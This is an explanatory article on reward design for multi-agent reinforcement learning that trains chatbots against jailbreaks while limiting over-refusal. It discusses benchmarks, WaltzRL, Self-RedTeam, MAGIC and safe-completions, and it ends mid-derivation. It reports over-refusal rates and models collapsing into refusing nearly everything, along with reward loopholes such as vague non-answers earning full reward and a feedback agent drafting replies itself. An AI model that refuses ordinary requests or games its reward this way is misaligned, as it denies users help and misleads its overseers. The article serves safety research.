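# Reward design for language model agents trained together to resist jailbreaks and stay helpful

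## What are over-refusal and under-refusal, and what does it mean to train several models together?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, applied to chatbot safety, trains two or more language models at once so that the system they form withholds dangerous help and still answers ordinary requests. A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When several models learn together, each gets its own score, and the reward function, the rule that sets those scores, largely determines which mistakes the finished system makes. The two main mistakes are over-refusal, which is refusing ordinary requests, and under-refusal, which is giving dangerous help. Reducing one tends to increase the other.

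### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Developers train chatbots to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets a model to give that help anyway. For example, a developer might train a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is, and the model declines. The user then asks for a letter in which the detective tells a friend how the case was solved, and the model writes it, naming the murderer.

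Under-refusal is giving harmful help that the model should have withheld, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How can I steal someone's heart?", which is about romance rather than theft. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) counts any refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists. This definition also covers more serious requests, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. When Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 in *XSTest*, it refused to say where to buy a can of coke. They attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

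*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a training experiment that shows the tension between the two errors. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions plus safety examples. When the safety examples contained only harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of test jailbreaks but refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts to the safety examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 1.7% and cut the rate of mistaken refusals to 1.6%. Models available in 2024 mostly still traded one error for the other. Across 32 of them, Cui and colleagues found that models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

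Refusing and being safe are different properties of a reply, and much of the reward design depends on distinguishing them. A reply can be harmless without refusing anything. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for password-cracking code, presenting it as part of a television plot, and the system's final reply offers a safe alternative answer, with a history of the technique and advice on defending against it. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FORTRESS* that a model may refuse in its first paragraph and carry out the malicious request in its second, so a program that only searches for the word "sorry" will wrongly count the reply as safe.

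| Prompt | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives the harmful help | Under-refusal |
| Harmful | Declines, then gives the help anyway | Under-refusal |
| Harmful | Declines and stops | Safe |
| Harmful | Gives harmless, related information | Safe, and usually more useful |
| Harmless | Answers | Correct |
| Harmless | Declines | Over-refusal |
| Harmless | Offers only something the user did not ask for | Over-refusal under XSTest's rules |

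In an example of the last row from Röttger and colleagues, a model asked about smashing a piñata suggests decorating it instead. Suggesting an alternative is a good way to answer a harmful request, but a poor reply to a harmless one like this.

### How tests count the errors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. Benign compliance is the share of harmless test prompts that the model answers, which equals 100% minus ORR if every reply either answers or refuses. Röttger and colleagues also allow for partial refusal. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) fully refused 38% of their safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Its benign compliance was therefore 40.4%, while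 its ORR was either 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count as refusals.

A judge, usually another language model, labels the replies. Zhang and colleagues use WildGuard, an open classifier that labels harm and refusal separately. They call a reply unsafe if WildGuard labels it harmful, and over-refusing if the prompt was harmless and WildGuard labels the reply a refusal.

Five test sets recur in this research:

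- WildJailbreak, the dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced, holds about 262,000 prompts with model replies, in four groups: direct harmful requests, direct harmless ones, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts dressed up like jailbreaks. Its separate test sets have 2,000 jailbreaks and 250 harmless lookalikes.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that models are prone to refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that simply answer everything.
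- XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand and 200 unsafe ones that mostly differ from them by a few words ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person").
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, lists 510 harmful behaviours to try to draw out of a model, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images.
- FORTRESS has 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each with a harmless partner on the same topic and four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply.

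These sets are still in use, for example in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which tests on WildJailbreak, FORTRESS and the hard part of OR-Bench. But the same prompts can yield different numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the reply length a test allowed could change ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. FORTRESS's own risk score is the average percentage of grading questions answered "yes", so it isn't comparable to the ordinary ASR that Zhang and colleagues report from running FORTRESS prompts through WildGuard.

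Recent models do much better than older ones on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, where lower scores are safer. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 15.6, against 74.4 for DeepSeek R1. However, some providers run filters that block a prompt before the model sees it. Scale AI gives a blocked adversarial prompt a harm score of zero and does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a provider whose filter blocked everything would get a perfect score on both measures.

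### Why hard test sets do not give the error rate in ordinary traffic

All of these prompts are deliberately hard. For the hard subset of OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues kept safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They also note that randomly sampled natural prompts produce very few refusals. An ORR of 10% on such a set therefore doesn't mean that one user in ten is refused.

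Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. A fifth of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, and 1% of the harmless prompts look harmful. The chatbot's ASR is 5% on hard jailbreaks and its ORR is 10% on hard harmless prompts, and it does far better on everything else.

| Kind of prompt | Number per day | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 200 | 5% | 10 harmful answers |
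| Direct harmful request | 800 | 0.5% | 4 harmful answers |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 9,990 | 10% | 999 refusals |
| Plainly harmless | 989,010 | 0.01% | 99 refusals |

The model gives 14 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 1,098 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. That refusal rate is about 0.11%, roughly a ninetieth of the test figure. Yet if the model refuses the other 986 harmful prompts, it issues 2,084 refusals in all, and 53% of them are mistaken. If harmful prompts were ten times as common, the same model with the same test scores would give 140 harmful answers, 9,860 correct refusals and about 1,088 needless ones, so only 10% of its refusals would be mistaken.

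The counts also don't measure how much damage each mistake does. One of those 14 harmful answers could do no damage, or more than all the refusals together.

Cui and colleagues do a similar calculation for their own data. They use a panel of three models to filter toxic prompts out of the benchmark, and the panel misses 16% of toxic prompts and removes 4% of safe ones. If 100 prompts in 1,000 are toxic, 16 toxic prompts and 864 safe ones remain, so 1.8% of the filtered dataset (16 / 880) is toxic. The dataset is clean despite the fairly high miss rate because few of the original prompts were toxic.

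### Training by score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the optimisation step as sampling answers from the model and rating them. Spelled out, one round goes like this:

1. The training program hands the model a prompt, and the model writes an answer, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A judge reads the answer and returns a number, the reward.
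3. The program subtracts a baseline, roughly what an average answer would have scored. The difference is the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. GRPO and REINFORCE++ do without the critic, which requires less computation. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopted, samples several answers to one prompt and takes the baseline from that group's scores. REINFORCE++, from the paper *REINFORCE++* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), takes it from the whole batch of training prompts. Both also divide by the standard deviation to put the advantages on a common scale.

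The choice of baseline changes what the model learns. Suppose a hard prompt has four answers that score 1, 0, 0, 0 and an easy one has four that score 1, 1, 1, 1. GRPO gives the hard prompt's good answer an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each bad answer about −0.6. The easy prompt's answers all get zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Across all eight answers, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so REINFORCE++ gives every good answer about +0.8 and every bad one about −1.3, whichever prompt it came from. Hu and colleagues argue that the batch baseline is steadier, but their argument relies on large batches, of about a thousand or more. Zhang and colleagues, who train with REINFORCE++, report a batch size of 32.

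One more term keeps the model from wandering. The judge makes mistakes, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit them. If a judge happened to rate any answer with a legal disclaimer as safe, training would fill the answers with disclaimers. The usual remedy is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a charge for drifting away from the starting model. In REINFORCE++ the program takes it out of the reward before subtracting the baseline:

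$$A_t = R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave token $i$ when it wrote the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ is the starting model's probability for the same token, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 0.01$. A token that has become twice as likely then lowers the reward by 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007. A hundred such tokens lower it by 0.69, which is most of a reward of 1.

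### Several models, several rewards

When several models are trained together, each goes through the same loop as a model trained alone, but its reward depends on what the others write, and the others keep changing.

In the adviser-and-answerer arrangement, a conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent reads the answer and may suggest a revision. WaltzRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses this arrangement and keeps both models in deployment. In an attacker-and-defender arrangement, the attacker rewrites prompts to cause errors and the defender tries to answer them well. Self-RedTeam, presented by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses a single model for both roles. A team of agents can also share one task, such as building software, where one agent plans the program, another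 writes it and a third checks it. AdvEvo-MARL addresses this kind of setting.

Game theory classifies games by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a positive-sum game, the players can all gain by cooperating, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe their pair. A general-sum game puts no condition on the rewards, so it includes both of those cases and everything in between, such as a team whose members share a reward for the finished job but also each earn a reward for their own part.

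A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a simplified zero-sum game, for example, the attacker sends either a disguised harmful prompt or a harmless prompt that looks just like it. The defender can't tell them apart and either refuses or answers. It gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and the attacker gets the opposite score. If the defender always refused, the attacker would win every round by sending harmless prompts, and if it always answered, the attacker would win every round by sending harmful ones. In the only equilibrium, each player picks between its two options at random with equal probability, and the defender is wrong half the time. To do better, the defender has to learn to tell the prompts apart.

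In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the outcome need not be good, even when the players want the same thing. Suppose an adviser and an answerer both earn 1 when the final reply is right. If the adviser writes nothing useful and the answerer ignores all advice, the adviser can't gain by writing better advice because the answerer would ignore it, and the answerer can't gain by paying attention because the advice is useless. Both would gain if they changed together.

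## How can one reward punish both harmful answers and needless refusals?

Every system of several models still needs a rule for scoring a single answer. The simplest rule checks only for harm, and a model can satisfy it by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a safety classifier, includes an experiment in which this happened. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with a reward of 1 when the model's reasoning and reply were both safe and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without reasoning first, the share of replies that WildGuard classified as safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The report gives only one refusal rate and does not specify whether it covers the 2,000 harmful test prompts, the 210 harmless ones, or both.

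To avoid this, the reward has to treat refusing a harmful request differently from refusing a harmless one, or measure how useful the reply is.

### Five outcomes and two scoring rules

WaltzRL gives its conversation agent 1 if the reply is neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise:

$$R_c = \mathbb{1}\{\neg\,\text{unsafe} \wedge \neg\,\text{overrefuse}\}$$

WildGuard labels the reply. Zhang and colleagues label the prompt by its source, counting the WildJailbreak prompts they use as harmful and the OR-Bench prompts they use as harmless.

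Self-RedTeam instead adds two separate terms. The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for the opposite. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. Both papers' formulas leave the weights as symbols, so the last column below sets them to 1 as an illustration.

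| Prompt | Reply | WaltzRL | Self-RedTeam and MAGIC | Same, with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe alternative answer | 1 | $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | 0 | $-r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ | 0 |
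| Harmless | Answer | 1 | $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ | +2 |

The rules differ most on safe alternative answers. WaltzRL gives them the full reward, while Self-RedTeam and MAGIC score them no better than a needless refusal, because the defender should have refused and didn't. In practice, the score depends a lot on what the classifier counts as a refusal. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then suggests something else may well count as one and earn the full +2, so the lower score mainly affects replies that offer something harmless without declining.

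Adding the terms can also give a reply that declines and then provides harmful help the same reward as a safe alternative answer. If the judge labels the reply both harmful and a refusal, the two terms cancel and it earns 0. Among replies that mostly earn −2, it would get a positive advantage. WaltzRL also gives it 0, but gives every other harmful reply 0 too. Setting $r_{\text{harm}}$ well above $r_{\text{refusal}}$ reduces the problem.

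MAGIC and Self-RedTeam also label replies slightly differently. MAGIC counts replies that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful. In its formula, whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the original request, before the attacker rewrites it, while in Self-RedTeam it depends on the rewritten prompt. So if an attacker accidentally removes the harm from a request, MAGIC's defender loses points for answering it, but Self-RedTeam's defender does not.

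### How likely must harm be before refusing pays?

Suppose a prompt's wording leaves it unclear whether the prompt is harmful, and let $p$ be the probability that it is harmful given that wording. Assume for now that answering a harmful prompt always does harm. Under WaltzRL's reward, refusing earns 1 with probability $p$ and answering does so with probability $1-p$, so refusing has the higher expected reward when $p > 1/2$.

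Under the added terms, the expected rewards are:

$$\text{refuse: } p(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}) + (1-p)(r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}) = r_{\text{harm}} + (2p-1)\,r_{\text{refusal}}$$

$$\text{answer: } -p(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}) + (1-p)(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}) = (1-2p)(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}})$$

Refusing minus answering is $2p\,r_{\text{harm}} + (4p-2)\,r_{\text{refusal}}$, which is positive when

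$$p > \frac{r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{harm}} + 2\,r_{\text{refusal}}}$$

With equal weights, the added terms favour refusing when the chance that a prompt is harmful exceeds 1/3. At a 40% chance, WaltzRL's reward is higher for answering (0.6 against 0.4), but the added terms give a higher reward for refusing (0.8 against 0.4). The threshold is lower than WaltzRL's because a needless refusal still earns the points for being harmless.

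Answering a harmful prompt doesn't always do harm, since the model may lack the knowledge to help. If answering such a prompt does harm half the time, answering earns $1 - p/2$ under WaltzRL's reward, and the threshold rises to 2/3. With the added terms at equal weights, answering a harmful prompt earns −2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of −1. Answering therefore earns $-p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p$ overall, against $2p$ for refusing, and the threshold is 2/5.

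The right threshold depends on how bad a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is as bad as nine needless refusals would want the model to refuse whenever $p$ exceeds 1/10. The added terms allow this if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is set to eight times $r_{\text{refusal}}$, but WaltzRL's reward has no weight to adjust.

Another complication is that $p$ reflects the training prompts rather than real traffic. Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. In a half-harmful training set, a prompt with the phrase is harmful with probability 2/3, so both rewards teach the model to refuse it. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful in real traffic, that probability falls to about 0.2% (0.00002 / 0.01001), and the model would refuse about 500 harmless prompts for every harmful one. To avoid this, it must learn features that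 separate harmful from harmless prompts much better than the phrase does.

### What a model earns by treating every prompt alike

All three systems train on about equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. WaltzRL uses 10,000 of each and MAGIC 15,000 of each, while Self-RedTeam draws 26,000 in equal shares. The average rewards on such a set, again assuming that answering a harmful prompt always does harm, are:

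| Behaviour | WaltzRL | Added terms, weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 |
| Always comply | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | (−2 + 2) / 2 = 0 |
| Refuse only harmful prompts | 1 | 2 |

Neither reward makes refusing everything the best policy, but the added terms make refusing everything clearly better than complying with everything. If 90% of prompts were harmful, an agent would also gain little from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because always refusing would already earn 0.9 out of 1 from WaltzRL's reward and 1.8 out of 2 from the added terms.

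The baseline also affects whether a model that has collapsed into refusing can recover. MAGIC uses GRPO, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every reply in its group is a refusal. WaltzRL and Self-RedTeam use REINFORCE++, which has a batch-wide baseline. With the added terms at equal weights, refusals of harmful prompts would earn 2 and refusals of harmless ones 0, giving advantages of +1 and −1. The model would then start to refuse harmless prompts less even before it had answered one. GRPO prevents recovery only if refusal is nearly certain, since a single answer in the group is enough to make the rewards differ.

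Zhang and colleagues tested their all-or-nothing reward on one model with no feedback agent. Average ASR on three test sets fell from 26.5% to 12.2%, and average ORR on two fell from 25.7% to 8.6%. So a simple reward can reduce both errors if the training set includes both kinds of prompt.

### Earlier approaches: a limit on harm, and scored rules

In the rewards above, the developer fixes the price of harm in advance. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts it during training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, summarise it as treating safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. In its general form, such a method solves

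$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $R$ is helpfulness, $C$ is the cost of harm and $d$ is the highest average cost the developer will tolerate. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight the cost gets relative to helpfulness. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the average cost is below $d$.

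The multiplier also sets a refusal threshold. Suppose every answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a harmful answer also scores 1 for harm, and a refusal scores 0 on both. If an answer has probability $p$ of being harmful, its expected reward is $1 - \lambda p$, so refusing has the higher expected reward when $p > 1/\lambda$. A multiplier of 2 gives WaltzRL's threshold of 1/2, and a multiplier of 10 gives 1/10. The developer doesn't have to guess the weights but still has to choose the limit $d$. The limit applies to average harm, so a model can meet it and still give harmful answers to some prompts. Over-refusal has no limit of its own and is penalized only through lost helpfulness.

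OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) split a written safety policy into clauses that give the model finer feedback. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a reward in this style. A safe reply earns 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a merely sensitive one, and complying with a sensitive prompt earns another 1.0. An unsafe reply gets no safety points, and a reply that fakes a tool call gets zero overall. If sensitive prompts are treated as harmless and $p$ is the probability that a prompt is harmful, refusing earns $1.5p + 0.5(1-p)$ on average and answering earns $1.5(1-p)$, so refusing earns more when $p$ is above 0.4. Unlike the rewards in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, this one gives a safe alternative answer the same score as a refusal.

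### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI replaced refusal training with what it calls safe-completions when it trained GPT-5. For each prompt related to safety, one reward model scores how well the reply follows the safety policy, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can score well on $h$ by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, with a clear explanation of the refusal and useful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to judge the user's intent, worked out the numbers when the question sounded like an engineering exercise and refused when the user asked for the same facts more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the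 numbers, pointed to fireworks safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

To compare this with the five outcomes, suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a safe alternative 0.5 and a bare refusal 0.1. The rewards equal these scores, except that a full answer to a harmful prompt earns 0. If the prompt is harmful with probability $p$, a full answer earns $1-p$ on average, so the safe alternative becomes the best choice once $p$ passes 1/2, and a bare refusal is never the best choice.

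Adding the two scores would work much less well. The bare refusal would earn 1.1 and the harmful help 1, so a small error in the helpfulness score could reverse their order. With multiplication, a reply with $s = 0$ earns 0 however helpful it is. But the product doesn't strictly enforce the policy, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict limits. A very helpful reply that breaks the policy slightly, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$, earns 0.7, more than the 0.5 for the fully compliant alternative. How often this happens depends on how much the safety model lowers $s$ for small violations.

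Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small drop on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. That gain is partly a result of the scoring, because a hard refusal scores 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3, and the reward trains the model to offer alternatives. The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

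However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the new model was also trained on examples of three kinds of reply (a direct answer, a partial answer within the policy, and a refusal with suggestions), whereas the older method trained models to either comply or refuse. Some of the improvement may come from those examples.

### Other ways to combine the scores

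The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* fixes its refusing model by capping a helpfulness score. An unsafe reply can score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while any other reply keeps its score. The refusal cap applies even when the prompt is harmful, so the reward pushes the model towards safe alternative answers. Although the training prompts were all harmful, the refusal rate fell from the original 12.9% to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of replies as safe. A second judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% safe, against 99.7% for the model trained on safety alone. In reasoning mode, the accuracy of the model with capped rewards on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

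Several 2026 methods score harmful and harmless prompts by different standards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards a reply to a harmless prompt for reasoning that recognises the prompt as harmless, for an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and for being correct and useful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) scores the final answer for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones, and mixes the two kinds of prompt to stop the model from collapsing into refusal.

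Kim and Kumar also reward the model for considering harmful ideas in its private reasoning on harmful prompts. They argue that a model that has thought through the dangerous reading of a prompt can better tell whether it applies. The bonus for harmful reasoning is capped at 0.3, compared with a maximum of 1 for a safe answer. When they first applied the total reward to every token, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable when they rewarded the reasoning tokens only for the reasoning and the answer tokens only for the answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusal among the open models of its size that they tested.

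*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that read both images and text, using a reward that adds weighted terms for safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts one for over-refusal. When the safety weight $w_s$ and the over-refusal weight $w_o$ were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely, so the researchers made $w_s$ much larger. The drawback is that refusing then earns more than answering even when a request is less likely to be harmful. If $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful, and the other terms are ignored, refusing earns $w_s - (1-p)w_o$ and answering earns $(1-p)w_s$, so refusing earns more when $p > w_o/(w_s + w_o)$. This threshold is 1/2 when the weights are equal and 1/10 when the safety weight is nine times the over-refusal weight. The model can also ask the user a clarifying question, which is often better than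 guessing. An efficiency term borrowed from earlier work had discouraged such questions in risky cases, so the researchers gave it a small weight.

### A vague answer that refuses nothing

A model can avoid both harmful answers and needless refusals by saying very little. Zhang and colleagues present one such case as a success. A user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, and the conversation agent refuses. After feedback, it replies that there are various perspectives, that some people stress the health of the planet and others economic growth, and that the matter is complex. The reply is harmless and isn't a refusal, but it doesn't say what the advantages would be.

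| Reward | Vague reply to a harmless prompt | Vague reply to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| WaltzRL | 1, as much as a good answer | 1, as much as a refusal |
| Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, weights at 1 | +2, as much as a good answer | 0, less than a refusal |
| Safe RLHF | Little helpfulness, no cost | Little helpfulness, no cost |
| *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* | 1.5, as much as a good answer | 1.5, as much as a refusal |
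| Safe-completions | Low, because $h$ is low | Low, because $h$ is low |
| Qwen3Guard's capped reward | Its helpfulness score | Its helpfulness score |
| Kim and Kumar | Low helpfulness score | About 1 for the final answer |

Rule-based rewards in general penalise vagueness only if one of the rules covers it.

Under WaltzRL's reward, a model that gave vague replies to every prompt would earn a perfect score. With the added terms at equal weights, a vague reply to an uncertain prompt earns $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of harm, while a full answer earns $2-4p$ and a refusal earns $2p$. The vague reply therefore beats the full answer whenever $p$ is above 0 and beats the refusal when $p$ is below 1/2. The threshold of 1/3 holds only for a model that must choose between refusing and answering in full. A separate helpfulness score removes most of the advantage of vague replies, and a judge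 that compares two answers and prefers the more useful one can do the same.

The experiments don't show that training makes answers vaguer in general, perhaps because the KL penalty keeps the models close to where they started. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, WaltzRL's conversation agent won 26.8% of comparisons before training and 26.7% after. But vague answers increase the reward on borderline prompts rather than ordinary ones, and WildGuard's labels don't measure vagueness on those borderline prompts.

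Liu and colleagues report that training on the game reward alone can make conversation worse. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, and adding ordinary instruction examples to the training raised it to 38.1%. But the reward probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same model scored 37.7% with no such examples when it was trained by self-play without writing private reasoning first.

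## How can an adviser be rewarded for improving another model's answer?

WaltzRL rewards its feedback agent mainly for the change in the conversation agent's score between the first answer and the revision. A reward that scores answers doesn't directly apply to a feedback agent, because it never answers the user. If it were rewarded whenever the final answer was good, it would get credit for answers that needed no help. Rewarding it only for spotting mistakes would give it no reason to explain how to fix them.

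### One exchange, step by step

Zhang and colleagues, who presented WaltzRL at the ICLR conference in 2026, start both agents from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but give each its own weights and its own system prompt. An exchange goes like this:

1. The conversation agent reads the user's prompt and writes a first answer.
2. The feedback agent reads the prompt and the answer, with a list of safety guidelines in its system prompt. It reasons about them in writing and then gives two true-or-false labels, one for whether the answer is unsafe and one for whether it over-refuses.
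3. In the same output, the feedback agent writes advice to the conversation agent. The whole output has to be in JSON, a structured format that lets a program pick out each part.
4. If both labels are false, the exchange stops and the user gets the first answer.
5. If either label is true, the program passes on the advice, without the reasoning or the labels, and the conversation agent writes a revised answer.

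The protocol allows for further rounds, but the published experiments stop after one round of feedback, so the revised answer goes to the user.

In one example, a user asks for legitimate methods to disguise the source of income, and the conversation agent refuses. The feedback agent labels this an over-refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, without helping anyone evade tax. The revised answer explains both and adds that anyone using them must comply with tax law. The conversation agent is instructed to use suggestions without mentioning them, so the user sees an ordinary answer.

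During training, each answer gets WaltzRL's usual score of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The training program then updates the two agents separately, each on its own reward.

### What the feedback agent earns

The feedback agent's reward is

$$R_f = \alpha\, R_{\text{DIR}}\, R_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{label}} + \gamma\, R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{DIR}}$ is the Dynamic Improvement Reward, the revised answer's score minus the first answer's score. $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if both of the feedback agent's labels are correct and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output is valid JSON. The weights are $\alpha = 0.65$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

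Training has two stages, each with 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 5,000 OR-Bench prompts. In stage 1, only the feedback agent learns. In stage 2, both agents learn and $\lambda$ drops to 0. Zhang and colleagues freeze the conversation agent at first because most first answers are already good by the end of joint training, which leaves the feedback agent few mistakes to learn from. If the feedback agent can fix 60% of bad answers, it earns the improvement reward in 24% of exchanges when 40% of first answers are bad, but in only 3% when 5% are bad.

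The table gives the total reward in each case, assuming valid JSON. The last column shows a variant without any label reward, $0.65\,R_{\text{DIR}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$, which the researchers also tried.

| First answer | Labels | What follows | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | No label reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | Exchange stops | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Wrong | Revision is still good | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
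| Good | Wrong | Revision is bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| Bad | Correct | Revision is good | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Correct | Revision is still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Wrong, both false | Exchange stops | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Wrong flaw named | Revision is good | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Wrong flaw named | Revision is still bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

None of these rewards limits how much of the answer the feedback agent may write itself. Zhang and colleagues saw the feedback agent draft an ideal reply, in quotation marks, for the conversation agent to use. If the conversation agent copies a good draft, the feedback agent gets the full improvement reward.

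### False alarms cost nothing in stage 2

$R_{\text{DIR}}$ is −1 when feedback turns a good answer into a bad one, but the feedback agent never receives this penalty in either stage. If it labels a good answer correctly, the exchange stops and the answer isn't revised. If it flags a good answer by mistake, $R_{\text{label}}$ is 0, which makes the product of the two terms 0. The product is therefore always 0 or 1.

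In stage 1, the feedback agent still forfeits the 0.25 for correct labels when it raises a false alarm. In stage 2, it earns 0.10 for a false alarm, the same as it would have earned by approving the answer.

This affects how sure the feedback agent needs to be before it flags an answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer has the flaw it would name, and $s$ the probability that the conversation agent then fixes it. In stage 1, flagging earns $0.1 + q(0.25 + 0.65s)$ on average and approving earns $0.1 + 0.25(1-q)$, so flagging earns more when

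$$q > \frac{0.25}{0.5 + 0.65s}$$

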